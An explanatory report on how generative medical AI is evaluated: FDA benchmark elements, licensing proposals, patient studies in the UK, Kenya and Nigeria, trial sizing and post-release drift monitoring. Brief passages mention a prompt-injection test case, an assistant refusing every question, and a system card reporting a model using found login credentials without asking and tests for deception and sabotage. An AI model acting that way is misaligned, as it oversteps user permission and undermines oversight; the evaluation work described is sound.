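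The study's weakness is that the researchers tested the model retrospectively on stored records, so no doctor or patient acted on its answers. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, and on admission the gap between the model and the better physician was only two patients. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession. Both specialised in internal medicine, and an emergency doctor might have done better on arrival.

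The model and the physicians worked from text, which put the physicians at a disadvantage because they normally see and question the patient. The text also came from nurses and doctors who had already decided what to ask and write down. This resembles the leakage in the first Epic sepsis model, though here the physicians had the same clues. A chatbot talking directly to a patient would have to collect the information itself.

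Emergency doctors first try to rule out whatever could kill the patient in the next few hours, and a list of diagnoses can miss the final answer without endangering anyone. To assess safety, researchers would need to count the lists that could have led to a dangerous decision. Even if they found none among the 76 patients, the upper bound on the rate of such lists would still be about 4%.

### The FDA's ten benchmark elements

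The FDA's discussion paper, which is not yet guidance, describes a "competency-based" approach to generative devices, in which the maker would test a set of abilities instead of every possible task. According to Innolitics, the agency reasons that doctors aren't tested on every situation they might meet either. The maker would first benchmark the finished product, then confirm the results in clinical settings.

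The FDA proposes ten elements for the benchmarks, in four groups. The table applies them to an imaginary assistant that answers questions from patients who take blood thinners.

| Group | Element | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | The user mentions a fall and a bad headache in the middle of a chat about diet |
| Safety | Staying within scope | The user pleads for a diagnosis of a mole, or pastes in text designed to override the product's instructions |
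| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | The user asks about a treatment on which guidelines disagree |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | The user has started an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | The user has missed a dose but doesn't say of which drug |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | The dose depends on kidney function, and the user gives an impossible body weight |
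| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The user has difficulty reading |
| Generalizability | Consistency | The tester asks one question twenty times, in different words |
| Generalizability | Results in subgroups | Users of different ages and dialects ask the same thing |
| Agentic ability | Acting safely | The assistant orders a repeat prescription and the pharmacy's system returns an error |

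The last group applies only to products that take actions. A maker would choose the relevant elements based on the product's intended use and its place on the FDA's risk grid.

As on the risk grid, excessive caution counts as a failure. An assistant that refused every question would never give dangerous advice, but it would fail the test of scope because it would refuse the questions it is meant to answer.

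The rest of the method resembles the testing of narrow tools. Makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance and score results against guidelines or expert-validated criteria. Innolitics considers the possible use of shared benchmarks important because reviewers could then compare products directly. Developers could also train towards shared tests more easily, so the secret test sets would matter even more.

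The approach makes coverage more manageable but doesn't fully solve the problem. A bound of 1% on serious errors takes 300 cases without a serious error for each element, or 3,000 for all ten, and separate bounds in five languages would take 15,000. Makers could generate many of these cases with simulated patients, though the FDA asks how they should allow for differences between simulated and real ones. Simulated patients tend to write clearly and answer the question, which people in pain don't always do. Each element also covers a very wide range of situations, so an assistant that recognises a head injury may still overlook internal bleeding.

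### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Because benchmarks may not predict performance in real use, the FDA proposes a second stage. It lists five methods, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients. For the blood-thinner assistant they might look like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the assistant on stored messages from patients and compares its replies with what clinicians advised. The emergency study in *Science* was a test of this kind.
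2. **Shadow deployment.** The assistant drafts replies to today's messages, but nobody involved in care sees them. This is the silent running that hospitals use for sepsis models.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the assistant, which has to ask the right questions to learn about a symptom.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the assistant's answers in real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from.
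5. **A prospective study.** Patients use the assistant and researchers record what happens to them, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every product would need a prospective study. This is reasonable for an assistant that explains clinic opening hours and how to store tablets. For one that advises on missed doses, the weaker methods leave a large gap in the evidence. Retrospective tests and shadow deployment keep the replies away from patients, so they can't show whether anyone would follow the advice. Actors playing patients respond to it, but they have nothing at stake and have learned their symptoms from a script.

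A maker also has to decide what to compare the product with. A biopsy can check the reading of a mammogram, but a question about dizziness may have many good answers. The FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", and it may judge some products by how well the clinician and the software perform together. WSGR notes that a maker could also use the care a patient would get without the product, such as a delayed specialist appointment or none at all.

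The choice of comparison could decide whether a product passes. Suppose the assistant handles 85% of questions safely, a panel of specialists 95% and a typical family doctor 80%. The assistant passes if the standard is the family doctor but fails if it is the panel. It might look excellent compared with no advice at all, but that comparison is fair only if the maker shows that patients would not otherwise have got advice elsewhere, such as by phoning a pharmacist.

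The FDA concedes that these studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and it asks for advice on how large they should be. Lenz, the device regulation specialist, considers the five methods reasonable and notes that they are already used for other devices, but expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the challenge. Lenz also says that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially what device makers call verification (checking that a product meets its written requirements) and validation (checking that it meets users' needs). The new terms may cause confusion without changing the tests much.

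### Licensing a model like a doctor

The comparison with doctors comes partly from academic proposals. Patel and Blumenthal suggest that a clinical model should pass certification exams, work under expert supervision as a newly qualified doctor does, and face regular reassessment. The FDA or a new public-private board could handle certification. They call their idea an oversight mechanism rather than a regulatory scheme, and they don't mean it to copy doctors' certification exactly. Patel's employer develops such models and would be subject to any rules that replaced the present ones.

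Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a more specific licence in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026, for systems that act without a clinician's supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman described how it would apply to a model providing primary care in a rural clinic:

- The model scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams.
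- It then works in the clinic for a supervised period, during which clinicians review its cases.
- It receives a licence for a limited set of tasks in that clinic, such as asking patients about their symptoms and suggesting what to do next. A clinician would still have to approve any prescription.
- The licence expires after a year or two unless the regulator renews it.

A new federal office would issue the licences and charge developers fees to pay for the work. Eric Bressman, also at Penn, had proposed a similar scheme in 2025. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a version in which selected health systems would run the supervised pilots, and state medical boards could take on continuing oversight and discipline.

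The main objection to relying on exam scores is that they predict less about a model than about a human candidate. Someone who can choose the right drug for heart failure can almost certainly also read a thermometer, remember what the patient said five minutes ago and notice when a question makes no sense. Medical boards don't have to test these skills because practically everyone who passes has them, but a model may reach the same score without them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 outscored unaided physicians but misread a patient's temperature as a fever. HealthBench results are similarly uneven, with average scores rising while performance in emergencies remains weak.

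Exams still have some use, since models that do better on one medical test generally do better on others. But examiners would need to test basic skills that they take for granted in people, and they can't be sure they've thought of them all. The exam in the proposed licence is also easy for models to pass now. The pass mark of the US licensing exam is around 60%, and a model scored 96% on similar questions in 2024.

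The supervised period would therefore have to provide most of the evidence. If clinicians reviewed 3,000 cases without finding a serious error, the rate of serious errors would probably be below 1 in 1,000 for patients like those at that clinic. This is more evidence than anyone normally asks of a young doctor, but it seems justified because a flaw in a licensed model recurs in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.

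The result would also depend on how carefully the supervisors checked. Chevon Rariy, a physician who sits on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that it is not realistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output. Rariy supports the idea of structured evaluation and recertification but thinks physician oversight is not enough by itself. For a limited supervised period, a developer could pay clinicians to do nothing but review outputs, which would make their checks more reliable than those of doctors reviewing between appointments.

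### Public comments on the competency approach

Some commenters on the FDA's paper objected to the idea of competency itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to test specific tasks under defined conditions, such as collecting a patient's history or recognising when to escalate, and to avoid implying that software has general, human-like competence. It also asked for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence for a review.

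The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules for its members, but its point is sound. If a product passes in "clinical knowledge", doctors might trust it with questions that nobody tested. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since the FDA would also choose its tests by intended use. Testing by task solves the coverage problem only if the product stays within those tasks, so its maker would have to show that users can't get it to do others.

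Hospitals and doctors' groups were more concerned with who does the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to make technology companies, which they consider best equipped to evaluate their own tools, responsible for safety and performance. The companies do have more resources, since few hospitals could check 30,000 answers, but they can't test a product on each hospital's own patients without the hospital's help.

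Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so a competence test modelled on licensing comes close to the states' role.

### Developers' system cards

Companies that develop general-purpose models run their own safety tests and publish many of the results in documents called system cards. Unlike the FDA, these developers want to know what harm a model could cause or enable no matter who uses it, where, or for what purpose.

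Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026 and has since replaced, is a typical example. Anthropic tested whether the model could carry out cyberattacks, do the work of an AI researcher without supervision, or give substantial help to someone trying to make biological or chemical weapons. It also measured how often the model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. Other tests looked for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or secretly sabotaging a task. Anthropic reported that when the model operated a computer, it sometimes took risky steps without asking the user first, such as using login credentials it had come across.

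Tests for dangerous capabilities examine the worst case. Testers try to get the best performance they can out of the model, sometimes with its safeguards removed, because a determined attacker would do the same. A low score on these tests is reassuring, whereas a low score on a medical benchmark is bad news, yet both kinds of test can measure the same knowledge. Detailed expertise in virology helps a model advise an infectious disease doctor, but it also raises concern about weapons.

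Good results in a system card are therefore poor evidence that a model will help patients. A model could refuse every request about weapons, never deceive anyone in testing, and still overlook a drug interaction. Likewise, an excellent medical product built on the model wouldn't show that the model is safe to release to everyone, because the product's limits don't apply when people use the model directly.

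The findings can still help a company that builds a medical product. If a model tends to act without permission, the company can require a clinician's approval before the product changes a prescription, then test whether the model can get around that requirement. Bergman told Penn LDI that the voluntary pre-release review of powerful models described in a White House order examines the model, "but clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". A hospital that wants the model to draft discharge summaries would still have to count the missing allergies and invented diagnoses in drafts made from its own records.

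## Testing a general-purpose model with real users and patients

Benchmarks and stored records cannot show whether a model's answers help anyone. A team at the University of Oxford therefore gave language models to members of the public, and teams in Kenya and Nigeria gave them to health workers.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They had also agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions that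 led them to choose it.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. People in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers registered this design in advance but added the tests of the models alone later.

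| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

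People without a model named a relevant condition in a little under half of their responses, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as those of model users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Across all four groups, participants chose the correct action 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

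Comparing the models alone with people using them is partly unfair to the models, because the models alone received the whole scenario in a doctor's wording. A nurse on a telephone line would also do worse with a caller's partial account, and the study had no group that spoke to a nurse or doctor. The comparison with ordinary searching is fairer, and it is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot. However, the participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe the symptoms better or worse.

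### Where the conversations failed

The table shows two losses, the second larger than the first. On average, the model named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on its own and in about 69% when it had to get its information from a participant. The share fell by at least another 34 points between the model's suggestions and the participant's answer.

The first loss came largely from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter, but the models' replies often contained too few questions.

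The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain the Australian emergency number.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few steered the model away from an error, so people without medical training can sometimes supervise it.

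Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. This is a serious problem for any plan to use simulated patients to test a model on thousands of requests, although better simulations may be possible.

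### Newer models, but mostly without users

All three models date from 2024, and participants used them between August and October that year. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may generate better questions. But researchers have tested them mainly on written cases, and in August 2026 *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) still cited the Oxford study for the gap between how a model performs alone and how the public performs with it.

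Some of the newer tests concern triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health that found it under-triaged more than half of clear emergencies, a figure based on only four written cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on the same cases and found under-triage rates between 17% and 50%, depending on the question and answer format. Across all 60 cases from the ChatGPT Health evaluation, the six models gave an acceptable answer 82% of the time in the original format.

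*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models, again on written cases. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated) included people using GPT-5.4, but they were 101 physicians working on written cases. Much of the loss in the Oxford study happened after the model had given a right answer, so better answers alone may not close the gap. Only a repeat of that study with real users would show whether they do.

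### Kenya: fewer errors in the notes

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult for them. When an officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks the notes in the background, but the officer still makes every decision. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell means there is advice, and a red pop-up shows a warning that the officer must read before continuing.

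Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers between January and April 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits from this rollout. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, the notes were rated by 108 physicians who did not know which officers had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
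|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These reductions come from the last seven weeks. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance, and visits with the tool ended with a red warning nearly as often as visits without it. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion in each clinic, coached officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with the tool that ended with a red warning dropped to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without it. So the same model had very different effects depending on how the clinics introduced it.

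The study has some weaknesses. OpenAI paid for it, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but random disagreement is more likely to hide an effect than to create one. The raters saw only the notes, which is a bigger concern because a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve the rating without changing what happened to the patient.

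Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. Treatment errors fell by 22% according to GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 13% according to the physicians' ratings. A developer that relied only on GPT-4.1's ratings would have reported a much larger benefit.

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 60% did not respond. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant.

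### Kenya: a trial that measured treatment failure

A randomised trial of the tool began in the same network four days after the rollout ended, with Gates Foundation funding. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The investigators randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because an officer would be unlikely to forget the tool's advice between one patient and the next. This made it a cluster-randomised trial, in which each officer's patients form a cluster.

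The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. The adjusted estimate is therefore about 23% fewer failures with the tool, though the data are consistent with anything from 45% fewer to 8% more.

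The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, but the adjusted ratio favoured the tool, probably because the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where the tool was used more, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is sound practice, but it changed the result so much that the direction depends on the statistical model. News reports used different figures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, whereas the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates.

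The notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient that the model cost to use.

#### The safety findings

Thirty-three serious adverse events occurred during the trial: 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The physicians examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases the physicians thought the officer's decision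 about whether to follow the advice was unjustified, which is a poor result for human supervision.

The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe, a stronger claim than the evidence supports, though its discussion section states that the trial could not detect rare harms. There were no attributable serious events among 4,693 patients, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be roughly 250 serious events. The confidence interval for death or hospital admission from any cause ranged from 70% lower odds to nearly double the odds.

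### Why both Kenyan results can be right

The 2025 study measured errors, while the trial measured treatment failure within two weeks. The error reductions in the 2025 study imply that, without the tool, physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. Treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's patients, so most documented errors did not lead to failure in that time. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the officer prescribes.

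Some benefits would also appear too late for a 14-day follow-up to detect. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might well have cleared up, and the follow-up would have recorded a success.

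The trial was also far too small to detect a plausible benefit. Suppose that 16% fewer diagnostic errors led to 16% fewer treatment failures, so that the rate fell from p₁ = 2% to p₂ = 1.68%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × 0.0361 / 0.0032², or roughly 28,000.

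If one patient in ten is lost to follow-up, the required number of patients rises to about 31,000 per arm. Clustering raises it further, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The investigators assumed that clustering would require 50% more patients. The table uses their assumption but leaves out losses to follow-up.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per arm, ignoring clustering | Total with clustering |
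|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 23% | 12,900 | 39,000 |
| 16% | 27,700 | 83,000 |
| 13% | 42,600 | 128,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a 50% fall, which was very optimistic. With the number of patients they analysed, the trial had only about a 15% chance of detecting a 16% fall. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. Even that may be too few, because if half of all treatment failures are unrelated to the officer's errors, a 16% cut in errors would reduce failures by 8%, and each arm would need about 115,000 patients before any allowance for clustering.

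Differences in how officers used the tool may also have mattered. The trial added no incentives to use it, whereas the larger effect in the earlier study appeared only after coaching. In that study, officers with the tool also gradually triggered fewer red warnings in the first place, presumably because they had learned from it. Any of them who joined the trial's control group would have brought that knowledge with them, narrowing the difference between the groups.

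### Nigeria: physicians who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better notes mean better care. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each of 660 visits, the worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently. Later, the physician rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which. No patient received treatment based on the model's advice, so the study measured the quality of the plans, not patient outcomes.

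The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians mostly disagreed, finding errors in 64% of the original plans and in nearly as many revised ones. The revised plans left out a necessary drug slightly less often (36% instead of 38%) but included about a quarter more unhelpful tests.

For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written notes alone.

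| Change in share of plans with an error, same 59 patients | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Academic physicians reading the notes | −15.8 |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | −3.6 (not significant) |

The researchers chose these patients because the treating physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large change, so the figures don't describe ordinary visits. They show that notes can look much better to a reader than to someone who has met the patient, which weakens the favourable Kenyan findings, since those relied on notes. But the academic physicians had more training and may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic physicians valued the model's advice more than the treating physicians did. In the Kenyan trial, officers with the tool made new diagnoses of high blood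 pressure no more often than those without it (4.7% of the relevant patients, compared with 5.5%).

The health workers did little to filter the advice. About 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the recommendations that workers followed.

### Other studies with patients

Few other trials have measured patients' health, and their results are mixed. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users of a generative chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison, since people on it know they are getting nothing. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises another study, in which a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety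 or depression among new and expectant mothers.

Google has tested its medical system AMIE at a primary care clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 patients, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. Schaekermann (2026) presents the work for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, but a study at one hospital with no comparison group is weak evidence that AI improves those relationships.

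### Benefit and harm in the same average

MASAI could use one outcome, interval cancers, because Transpara looks for one disease. AI Consult advises on conditions ranging from rashes to malaria, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed main outcome for such a tool. Treatment failure applies to every patient, but it combines conditions on which the model may have opposite effects.

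Suppose a clinic treats 9,000 patients with infections and 1,000 with heart problems, and treatment fails for 2% of each group. A tool cuts failures among the infection patients from 180 to 150 but raises them among the heart patients from 20 to 50, so the total stays at 200. A trial comparing total failures would show no effect, even though the risk for heart patients rose from 2% to 5%.

In a milder example from real clinics, the Nigerian study counted tests that workers planned for patients who had no relevant symptoms or turned out to be negative.

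| Condition | Unneeded tests before advice | After advice | Cases left untested before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

The model reduced waste for malaria but increased it for the other two conditions, a difference that a single figure for all testing would not show. Missed cases did not change significantly for any of the three conditions.

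Splitting a trial's results by condition afterwards rarely helps, because the groups are too small. About 250 patients in each arm of the Kenyan trial had a cardiovascular diagnosis. At a failure rate of 2%, there would be about five failures in each arm, and even twice as many in one arm as in the other could easily be due to chance.

### Results for models that have been replaced

By the time a trial appears in a journal, developers have usually released better models. The Oxford results came out 16 months after the last participant finished. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and appeared about a year after enrolment ended. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang and Lee, 2026), a Korean pilot published in November 2026, also used GPT-4o. It enrolled only 45 dialysis patients and measured how much information they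 still needed, not their health.

Agweyu and colleagues reasonably call their results a "temporal benchmark" instead of a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Old trials still have some value, because the rate of treatment failure in Nairobi, the number of patients a trial needs and officers' tendency to ignore warnings do not depend on the model's version. Clinics also don't always want the most capable model. Penda chose speed over the extra accuracy of reasoning models, because advice that arrives after the officer has explained the treatment is hard to act on.

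Researchers could run a new model on Penda's stored notes to see which warnings it would give, much as the MASAI team can rerun Transpara on stored mammograms. They cannot replay a conversation with a patient this way, because each message from the patient depends on the model's previous reply.

### Better trial designs

Investigators could choose a few conditions in advance and give each its own outcome, such as blood pressure after six months. Outcomes that are more common than treatment failure need far fewer patients. If 30% of patients with high blood pressure had a poor result, detecting a 16% relative fall would take about 1,400 patients per arm before adjusting for clustering, compared with 28,000 for treatment failure. The list has to be short, because a trial that tested 20 conditions separately would have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. It should include conditions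 where harm is likely as well as those where the developer expects success. The trial would leave the remaining conditions largely untested.

A platform trial is an ongoing trial in which several products share one control group, and products can join or leave over time. Researchers would not need to recruit clinics and set up follow-up again for each new model. Each product would still need enough patients of its own, and researchers should compare it only with control patients from the same period. A large network could supply enough visits. Penda's 2025 rollout produced about 40,000 usable visits in 11 weeks, so 83,000 would take around five months. Finding out what happened to the patients would be harder, because six in ten did not answer Penda's routine calls.

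Researchers could also test a method of deployment instead of a model version. The trial would compare ordinary care with care that included the warning system, training and coaching for officers, and a rule for deciding when a new model may replace the old one. AI Consult would suit this design because Penda built it to work with any general model. The result would apply to clinics that adopted the same method, even after the original model was replaced. However, the average result could hide a bad version, just as it could hide harm in one condition. Investigators would therefore need to record which version each patient's clinician used and decide in advance how much worse a version must perform before they stop using it.

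## Monitoring software after release and controlling its updates

A trial or accuracy test evaluates one version of a product on patients from one period. After release, the software and the conditions of its use change, so the evidence gradually goes out of date. Makers and hospitals therefore have to keep measuring performance, and regulators have to decide which updates need a new review.

### Drift

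Drift is a change over time in a tool's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to disease, that alters the tool's performance. It can happen even if the software stays the same. A screening centre may buy new X-ray machines, or start inviting younger women, whose denser breasts make cancers harder to see. US hospitals switched to the ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015. A model that used the old codes would then have lost part of its input unless someone translated between the two sets of codes.

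Changes in clinical practice are harder to notice. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and a model has learned to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing every emergency patient, the order no longer indicates suspected sepsis, and the model raises more false alarms. Effective alerts can also make a tool look less accurate than it is. When an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the record shows an alert but no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm.

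The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model encountered drift when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients after postponing planned operations. Alerts per patient rose by a factor of about 2.2 (1.43 / 0.65). Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, and a count of alerts does not distinguish correct ones from false ones. But *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

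### Monitoring a narrow tool

The people monitoring a narrow tool can track its inputs, how often it raises an alert, and how well its results agree with later diagnoses. Inputs are the quickest to check. For a mammography tool, a weekly count of exams by machine, image format and patient's age would show that a new type of scanner was in use before anyone knew whether the scanner affected accuracy.

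The imaginary tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags about 543 of every 10,000 screening exams, with a standard error of about 23 due to chance. A common choice is to issue an alert when a count is more than three standard errors from its expected value, which here means fewer than 475 or more than 611 flagged exams. The table shows the effects that two kinds of deterioration would have.

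| Per 10,000 exams, 50 of them with cancer | Flagged | Cancers the tool misses |
|---|---|---|
| Performance as tested | 543 | 5 |
| Specificity falls to 93% | 742 | 5 |
| Sensitivity falls to 70% | 533 | 15 |

The alert rate would rise immediately with the loss of specificity, but the far more dangerous loss of sensitivity would not noticeably change it, because cancers make up so few of the flagged exams.

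Cancers that the software misses come to light only when they are diagnosed later. Radiologists find some within weeks, on exams the software did not flag, and the rest appear as interval cancers over the next two years. If radiologists come to trust the software, they will find fewer of its misses, so the early figures will overstate its sensitivity. A centre that screens 2,000 women a year sees about 10 cancers, too few to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 70% with any confidence, so someone has to pool results from many centres.

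An action limit is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. A hospital should decide in advance who can switch the tool off and how staff will work without it. Michigan's doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis without the tool. Withdrawal would be harder for a screening centre that had adopted the MASAI trial's procedure, because returning to two readers per exam would increase the number of readings by nearly 80%.

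US rules do not automatically require a manufacturer to retest a product that drifts. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality management regulation requires new verification after release when the design changes, but drift can degrade performance without a design change. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on this problem. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, including performance metrics, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

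### Change control plans

Makers can often correct drift by retraining the software or changing its threshold, but a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application to the FDA. Makers can list the changes they foresee in a change control plan, which the FDA approves along with the device. They can then make those changes without a new application. According to Covington, the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

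The FDA's guidance on these plans, which became final in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- A description of each planned modification, such as retraining a mammography tool to accept images from another manufacturer's machines.
- A protocol for making the modification. It covers how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the software, which pass marks a new version must reach, and how users will learn of the update.
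- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

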